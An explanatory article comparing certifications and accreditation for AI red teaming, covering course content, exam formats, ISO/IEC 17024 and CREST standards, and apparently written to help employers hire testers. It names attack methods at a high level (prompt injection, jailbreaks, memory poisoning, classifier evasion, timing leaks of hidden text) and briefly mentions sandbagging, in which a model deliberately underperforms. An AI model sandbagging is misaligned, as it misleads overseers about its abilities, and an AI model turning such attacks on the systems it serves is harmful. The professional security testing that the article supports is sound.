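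To pass, candidates must write a report of commercial quality as well as carry out the attacks, according to Hack The Box's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)*. SysReptor's *HTB COAE Report* (2026), a template for the exam, is laid out like a client report, with a confidentiality statement, a contact list and an assessment overview.

The course goes further into adversarial machine learning than OffSec's syllabus does. Belt, the penetration tester who wrote about qualifying, found the module on attacking data and the two on evading classifiers the hardest, which he attributes to the mathematics rather than the tools. Students do most of the practical work in Jupyter notebooks, which combine text with code they can run piece by piece, so they can see how an altered input changes at each step.

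Belt advises students to derive the main formulas by hand and then write at least one attack from an empty notebook. When a module assumed mathematics he didn't know, he looked for an explanation elsewhere and then returned to the module. He also started building his own collection of attack programs, because writing code for others to use forced him to understand it better than running an exercise did.

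He warns candidates to plan the exam week in advance. Hack The Box allows ten days for some of its other advanced exams, and an AI assessment has many parts to cover. He also says he has seen technically strong people lose marks on similar certifications because of poor reports.

This account comes from one successful candidate, who already had experience attacking systems that use MCP. *An Adventure into the Realm of AI Red Teaming* is a diary by someone who started with less experience. The diarist notes that Hack The Box lists an intermediate web exploitation course as a prerequisite, and admits to having little background in Python or machine learning and none in linear algebra.

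### Shorter and narrower courses

Learn Prompting, an education company that also organises the prompt-hacking competition HackAPrompt, offers a narrower exam, the *AI Red Teaming Professional Certification (AIRTP+)*. It covers prompt injection, jailbreaking and defences in 24 hours of practical questions and challenges. The exam costs $299 with one attempt, or $1,199 with a self-paced course and a second attempt. It suits someone who wants to test how models respond to hostile text, but its description doesn't include supply chains or moving through a company's network.

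The training company SANS teaches a wider range in its three-day course, *SEC536*. The 15 main labs include ones on poisoned memory, computer vision, web interfaces and MCP servers. The course also covers some subjects that the other courses rarely mention. In one lab, students measure how long a system takes to respond, which can reveal hidden text piece by piece. In another part of the course, they look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can.

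The matching exam, GIAC's AI Penetration Tester (GAIPT), goes on general sale on 9 February 2027. Until then, people can buy it only with an affiliated course. GIAC promises practical tasks on virtual machines, but all seven published objectives are phrased as things candidates should "understand" or "be familiar with". As of early December 2026, GIAC had not published a pass mark or the number of questions. GAIPT is separate from GOAA, GIAC's credential for using AI to attack other targets. The GOAA exam has 56 questions, lasts two hours and has a pass mark of 67%.

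The security company SpecterOps announced an eight-hour course on 30 September 2026. Students build, evaluate, attack and defend language models and agents, according to Schroeder (2026) in *Introducing Adversary Intelligence*. Lagonsin (2026), in *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course*, says SpecterOps made the course with OpenAI. Students get 30 days with the material and a separate 30 days with OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Only part of the course covers attacks on AI, since it also teaches students to use AI for threat modelling and for understanding how unfamiliar software works. Lagonsin mentions no exam.

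### The main options compared

Prices are list prices in US dollars. The last column gives the dates of the course and exam details.

| | Exam | Training | Expected background | Price | Available from | Main content | Details from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COASP | 6 hours: 65 multiple-choice questions, 5 tasks | 5 days, 30 labs | 2–3 years in security; official training can replace the 2 years | From $1,699 | March 2026 | Broad survey, from classifiers to incident response | 23 March, 27 April and 26 November 2026 |
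| OSAI | 24-hour attack, then 24 hours for a report | 50–100 hours | Solid security skills, basic knowledge of AI | From $1,749 | Course March 2026, exam July 2026 | Agents, retrieval, MCP and company networks | 4 June to 17 October 2026 |
| COAE | 7-day attack, with a report | 12 modules | Intermediate web exploitation | Annual subscription | April 2026 | Adversarial mathematics, data attacks and LLM applications | 2 April and 11 June 2026 |
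| AIRTP+ | 24 hours of practical questions and challenges | Optional self-paced course | Familiarity with LLMs helps | $299, or $1,199 with course | On sale in November 2026 | Prompt injection, jailbreaks and defences | 30 November 2026 |
| SEC536 and GAIPT | Supervised practical tasks | 3 days, or 18 hours self-paced | Web interfaces and application security | Listed with class dates | Exam on general sale February 2027 | LLM applications, agents, vision and model misbehaviour | 28 November and 4 December 2026 |
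| SpecterOps | None reported | 8 hours | Work in security | Not reported | September 2026 | Attacking AI, and using AI in security work | 30 September and 15 October 2026 |

The exam and course lengths aren't directly comparable. OSAI candidates have to eat and sleep within their 24 hours, and few COAE candidates will work for the full seven days. SANS counts teaching hours, while OffSec's estimate of 50 to 100 hours allows for students working at different speeds.

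The best choice depends on what the tester expects to attack. For the kettle company's support assistant, OSAI and SEC536 seem to fit best because both cover agents, retrieval and the software around the model. Someone who will mostly test fraud classifiers or malware detectors would get more from COAE. COASP might suit a security manager who needs to recognise many kinds of attack but will rarely carry one out.

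### What does each newcomer have to learn?

Most of the main courses ask for security experience first. SANS wants students to be comfortable with web interfaces and general application security, and considers a background in AI helpful but not essential. OffSec asks for solid security skills and only basic familiarity with AI. These companies evidently think it is easier to teach a penetration tester about AI than to teach a machine-learning engineer about security.

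Belt's experience partly supports them. He already knew how to map a system, look for misplaced trust and combine small flaws into a serious attack, and these skills carried over. He also found the modules on LLM applications familiar, because many of the flaws were in the code that connected the model to other software. But he lacked the mathematics of evasion.

A penetration tester also has to learn to measure the success rate of attacks that work only some of the time. The published syllabuses cover this less than the attacks, although SANS says it teaches the measured success rate of each jailbreak technique.

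Machine-learning engineers start with the opposite strengths. They usually know Python and gradients, and are used to measuring how a model performs over many examples. They may never have stolen a login session, taken over an administrator's account or moved from one machine to another. They may also be unused to working under rules of engagement, or to showing a client that an attack could cause harm without causing any.

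Suppose an engineer and a penetration tester each test the support assistant. The engineer might run the refund email 50 times and report its success rate correctly, but never check whether the payment service limits the number of refunds per customer. The penetration tester would probably check the payment service on the first day, but might call a prompt injection "fixed" after it failed twice.

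For engineers, AI Red Team Academy may be an easier start than the commercial courses. It is free, has more than 60 hours of material, and requires basic machine learning, Python and command-line experience, but not a career in security. Engineers would still need to study web and network attacks before an exam like OSAI. SANS suggests taking its general courses on attackers' methods (SEC504) and company penetration tests (SEC560) before SEC536. That route is thorough, but it requires paying SANS for all three courses.

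Penetration testers can try the subject cheaply before committing to an exam. Antisyphon Training scheduled a four-hour live workshop on attacking LLM applications for March 2026, at $25. The Linux Foundation's *Offensive AI Exploits and Security (LFWS320)* is a fuller course, built around the ten risks in OWASP's LLM list. OffSec's *Introducing the AI Red Teaming Upskill Program* describes six stages for companies training a whole team, and each employee starts at the stage that matches their ability.

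Penetration testers and engineers who are new to this work can both learn a lot by building a small assistant with invented customers and a dummy payment server, then attacking it. A penetration tester could run one prompt injection 50 times and calculate the confidence interval for its success rate, then write FGSM from scratch to fool a simple digit classifier. An engineer could try to reach another customer's record through the ordinary web code, without using the model. Each should then see whether someone who wasn't there can repeat the test from the written finding.

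## What does a certificate prove, and who asks for one?

A certificate proves that its holder met an exam's requirements on a particular day. Whether the holder could also test the kettle company's support assistant depends on how closely the exam resembled that work. Some employers also want the exam checked by an outside body. The US Defense Department, for example, accepts only accredited certifications for its cyber workforce, and COASP wasn't accredited in August 2026.

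### Recall, lab work and client work

A multiple-choice question shows whether a candidate knows a fact or can recognise the right answer. Someone might pick "indirect prompt injection" from four options without ever having made such an attack work. These questions are still useful because they cover many topics quickly, and a tester who has never heard of poisoned memory won't look for it.

A lab exam shows whether the candidate can carry out an attack. But the examiners planted the weaknesses, so the candidate knows there is something to find and roughly what counts as finding it. Nobody knows how many weaknesses the support assistant has. Its testers have to decide when to stop looking, judge whether an odd reply could cost the company money, and persuade a developer to change the payment code. A lab also has no real customers for a careless candidate to harm.

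A draft standard from ISO, the international standards body, defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results" (ISO, 2025). It defines validity as evidence that an assessment measures what it is meant to measure. The most useful evidence for an employer would be that people who pass do better work than people who fail.

Suppose 40% of the applicants for a testing job could do it well, and an exam passes 85% of them and 30% of the others. The share of passing applicants who could do the job is

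(0.40 × 0.85) / (0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.30) = 0.34 / 0.52 ≈ 0.65, or 65%.

The certificate raises the employer's estimate from 40% to 65%. If the exam passed 60% of the weaker applicants, perhaps because they had memorised leaked questions, the estimate would rise only to 49%.

An exam's overall pass rate doesn't reveal either of these rates. To measure them, a researcher could give people who passed and people who failed the same realistic system to test, then have someone grade their reports without knowing who had passed. Comparing certified with uncertified employees would be easier but less informative, because people who choose to study for an exam may already have been more skilled or motivated.

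EC-Council promotes its course with testimonials from two people who took it. Both praise the practical content, but neither describes testing a client's system.

### What ISO/IEC 17024 requires

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for organisations that certify people. It covers many trades, and *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*, a guide from Ireland's accreditation body, INAB, mentions welders and gas appliance installers. An accreditation body checks that a certifying organisation follows the standard. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) does this for EC-Council.

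According to ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a third edition replaced the 2012 one in March 2026 and added requirements for using AI in the certification process. IAS (2026), another accreditation body, gives the organisations it accredits 36 months to adopt the new edition. The draft that ISO circulated in 2025 may differ from the final text in places, but its main demands on a certifier are clear:

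- Analyse the job. The certifier identifies the tasks that a competent person performs and the skills each one takes, then checks that the exam covers them.
- Make results comparable. Every version of the exam must be equivalent in content and difficulty, and the certifier must have evidence of this.
- Keep the exam independent of any training the certifier sells.
- Advertise accurately.
- Choose a renewal period that takes account of changes in technology.

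A job analysis for AI testers would probably include measuring how often an attack works. OffSec's exam guide lists no points for this, so an accreditor might ask why.

ISO's draft treats selling both a course and its exam as a threat to impartiality, because the seller has a reason to let its own students pass. The draft allows it if, among other conditions, the certifier doesn't suggest that its course gives candidates an advantage or require that course when an equivalent one exists. IAS (2017) lists much the same rules in a presentation on the 2012 edition, so they aren't new.

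Matching an exam to a careful job analysis provides some evidence of validity, though weaker evidence than comparing how people perform. ISO also accepts, in its introduction to the new edition, that other forms of qualification suit some situations better than certification.

### Is COASP accredited?

Accreditation applies to named certifications, so EC-Council's accreditation doesn't automatically cover COASP. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* for EC-Council lists eight certifications, including the Certified Ethical Hacker and, since 13 February 2026, the Certified Penetration Testing Professional (CPENT). COASP isn't on the list. EC-Council's *Accredited Cyber Security Programs & Recognition* listed the same eight in August.

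In its COASP brochure, EC-Council describes itself as "an ANAB ISO/IEC 17024-accredited organization". This is true, but it's easy to misread as saying that COASP itself is accredited. ANAB's certificate refers readers to ANAB's website for the current list of accredited credentials, so an employer who needs one should check there before paying for an exam.

COASP may well lack accreditation because it is new. EC-Council was still recruiting for a beta exam in April 2026, and INAB, for comparison, accepts applications only from certifiers that have already developed and validated a scheme. Without accreditation, employers have to rely on EC-Council's own description of how it sets the exam, but this doesn't show that the exam is bad.

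EC-Council says that it tries out each version of an exam on a sample group and has a committee of experts oversee the analysis. Setting each version's pass mark by its difficulty can also be fair. Suppose a candidate with just enough skill to pass would score 64% on a hard version and 79% on an easy one. Using those scores as the pass marks would require the same skill on both versions, whereas a single mark of 70% would fail this candidate on the hard version and pass them on the easy one. A wide range of pass marks therefore doesn't show that an exam is careless, provided that the difficulty ratings are right.

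EC-Council also tells applicants that no mode of training gives an advantage in the exam, and asks them to report any training partner who claims otherwise. This is close to what ISO asks for, although the statement on the COASP page names a different EC-Council exam, presumably because someone copied it from that exam's page.

### Checking COASP's other claims

EC-Council's brochure lists three years of experience as a prerequisite for the course, while its certification page lists two years for people who take the exam without official training. EC-Council therefore asks for more experience from its students than from people who skip the course, which is odd but not contradictory.

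According to the same page, anyone who has attended official training can apply, whatever their experience. Unless EC-Council enforces the three-year rule for its five-day course, the course can replace two years of work. An employer therefore can't infer from the certificate that its holder has ever worked in security. Under ISO's draft, a training prerequisite must not reduce the certification requirements, so an accreditor might question this route.

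The page's pass-mark range of 60–85% appears to describe EC-Council's exams in general. The brochure's 70–80% may be the range for COASP.

EC-Council calls COASP the first certification built specifically for AI red teamers, but doesn't say which other credentials it considered. Whether the claim is true may depend on whether a narrow exam on prompt attacks, such as Learn Prompting's AIRTP+, counts, and being first isn't evidence of quality.

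In late April 2026, EC-Council also still described COASP on its certification page as "the only credential built for offensive AI security work with outcomes you can demonstrate". Hack The Box had already launched the COAE, which has a week-long practical exam, so the claim was wrong by then and may have been wrong earlier.

EC-Council says in one place that prompt injection affects more than 73% of AI deployments in production, and in another that over 73% of LLMs are vulnerable to it. These are different claims, since thousands of deployments can use the same model. EC-Council attributes the figure to the security company Resecurity and says Resecurity was citing OWASP's 2025 list.

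Other websites give different origins for the figure. SoftwareSeni attributes it to an audit by Cisco. A post from ENERGENAI, a company that runs an AI system as a security analyst, attributes it to OWASP's 2026 list, but the post was online by March 2026 and OWASP didn't release that list until August. None of the three explains how many systems were tested, how they were chosen or what counted as vulnerable.

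Those details could change the number completely. In Gray Swan's first competition, all 22 models failed at least once, but only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Someone could describe the same results as "100% of models are vulnerable" or "97% of attacks fail".

EC-Council's broader point that prompt injection is a serious risk doesn't depend on the figure. OWASP ranks it first, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that recorded incidents are relatively few.

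EC-Council also advertises that 87% of organisations report AI-driven attacks, a figure it credits to IBM. Those are attacks carried out with AI's help, so the figure is a better reason to study for GIAC's GOAA than to learn to attack a company's own AI.

The course page also gives median salaries for four jobs, from $112,000 for an AI data engineer to $183,000 for an AI security engineer. Three of the four jobs mainly involve building AI systems. The figures are for job titles, not COASP holders, so they don't show how much the certificate adds to pay.

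### CREST's two standards for firms

The kettle company is hiring a firm, so it has reason to ask about more than the skills of one employee. CREST, the industry body that accredits penetration-testing firms, introduced AI standards for them in July and August 2026.

The July standard is for firms that use AI in their own work. Simpson (2026), announcing it for CREST, describes two additions to the existing requirements. One covers how a firm governs and discloses its use of AI, and the other covers AI in penetration tests. CREST wants the use of AI in these tests to be controlled, authorised and professionally supervised. The standard matters to the kettle company if its testers plan to attack the support assistant with an AI agent.

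CREST's standard is optional. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, no firm had passed when CREST launched it, though CREST expected the first to pass within a month. CREST can enforce the standard through its existing complaints and disciplinary process.

CREST's August standard, Security Testing of AI, is for firms that test other companies' AI systems. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, methods, tools, governance and quality controls, the competence of its testers, and the evidence behind its conclusions. The scope includes the retrieval store, memory, tools and any software that acts on the model's output. A firm must also hold CREST's ordinary penetration-testing accreditation or apply for both together. *Testing the testers*,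 published by Compare the Cloud, adds that firms outside CREST can apply.

The table compares what the kettle company could learn from each kind of credential.

| Question | Personal certificate from a practical exam | CREST's August accreditation |
|---|---|---|
| Can this tester carry out an attack? | Yes, in a lab | CREST looks at testers' competence, but the company should ask who will do the work |
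| Does the firm have a sound method for testing AI? | No evidence | Assessed |
| Does the firm control the quality of its work? | No evidence | Assessed |
| Are the firm's tools suitable? | No evidence | Assessed |
| Will this test find the important weaknesses? | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The break-ins during Irregular's tests show why it matters to assess the firm. No tester would have learned from passing an exam that the test environment was connected to the internet. An assessor who examined the firm's controls would have been more likely to notice, although nobody has shown that CREST's assessment would have caught this fault.

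Demand is harder to judge for the August standard than for the July one. In CREST's own research, 69% of penetration-testing firms already used AI, and 85% expected clients to want more openness about it. These figures cover testing firms' use of AI, not how many clients want their own AI tested. As evidence of that demand, CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, cites requests from members whose clients had started using AI. The member firms that praised the standard in the press could profit from it. Tarre considers it an open question whether buyers will use the accreditation to choose between firms.

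### Who requires a test, and who requires a certificate?

A law can require a company to test its AI without specifying who does the testing. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those that pose a "systemic risk", to carry out adversarial testing and document it. Article 15 will require developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to take security measures, where appropriate, against poisoned data, inputs designed to fool the model, and attacks on confidential information.

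Neither article names a certificate that a tester must hold. Article 15 doesn't prescribe a penetration test either, but a developer would find it hard to show that its measures work if nobody had tried attacking them. The support assistant would probably fall outside both articles, because the kettle company didn't develop the underlying model and answering questions about kettles is unlikely to count as high-risk.

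ANAB's *secure tech* explains that under the US Defense Department's Manual 8140.03, certifications for individuals in the department's cyber workforce programme must have ANAB accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024. Training programmes need accreditation under a different standard. In August 2026, EC-Council listed six of its certifications as recognised under the programme, and COASP wasn't one of them.

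COASP aligns with the department's description of an AI test specialist's work, so the course may be useful to someone preparing for that job, but this alignment doesn't make the certificate count towards the department's requirement. Even accreditation may not be enough, since CPENT and another EC-Council certification, the Certified Cybersecurity Technician, have ANAB accreditation but weren't among the six.

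### How fast does a syllabus date?

Within five months of the COASP course's launch, OWASP replaced the 2025 list that the syllabus uses. Meiri (2026) says in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, a post for the security vendor Akamai, that excessive agency and hidden context exposure have become more prominent. A student who learned the old list would still need only an hour or so to catch up.

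Practical knowledge of particular models goes out of date much faster. Anthropic's Opus 5 resisted attacks on computer-use agents far better than Opus 4.6 had a few months earlier. Most of the prompts that worked in the spring may fail by autumn, but a candidate who knows how to trace whose permissions an agent uses, or how to calculate a confidence interval, can still do so with next year's models.

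Renewal rules are supposed to deal with this. ISO's draft requires certifiers to confirm that a person is still competent, and INAB describes certificates that last three years. Three years is a long time in this field, and continuing-education credits like EC-Council's may show only that someone attended courses. If a credential never expires, as with OffSec's basic OSAI, an employer should check when it was earned.

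An employer can get more recent evidence by asking a candidate for a redacted report from the past six months or by setting a short trial. The kettle company could give each applicant four hours with a copy of the support assistant, invented customers and the dummy payment server. It could judge whether the applicant agreed on the limits before starting, measured how often each attack worked, and wrote findings that the company's developers could follow.
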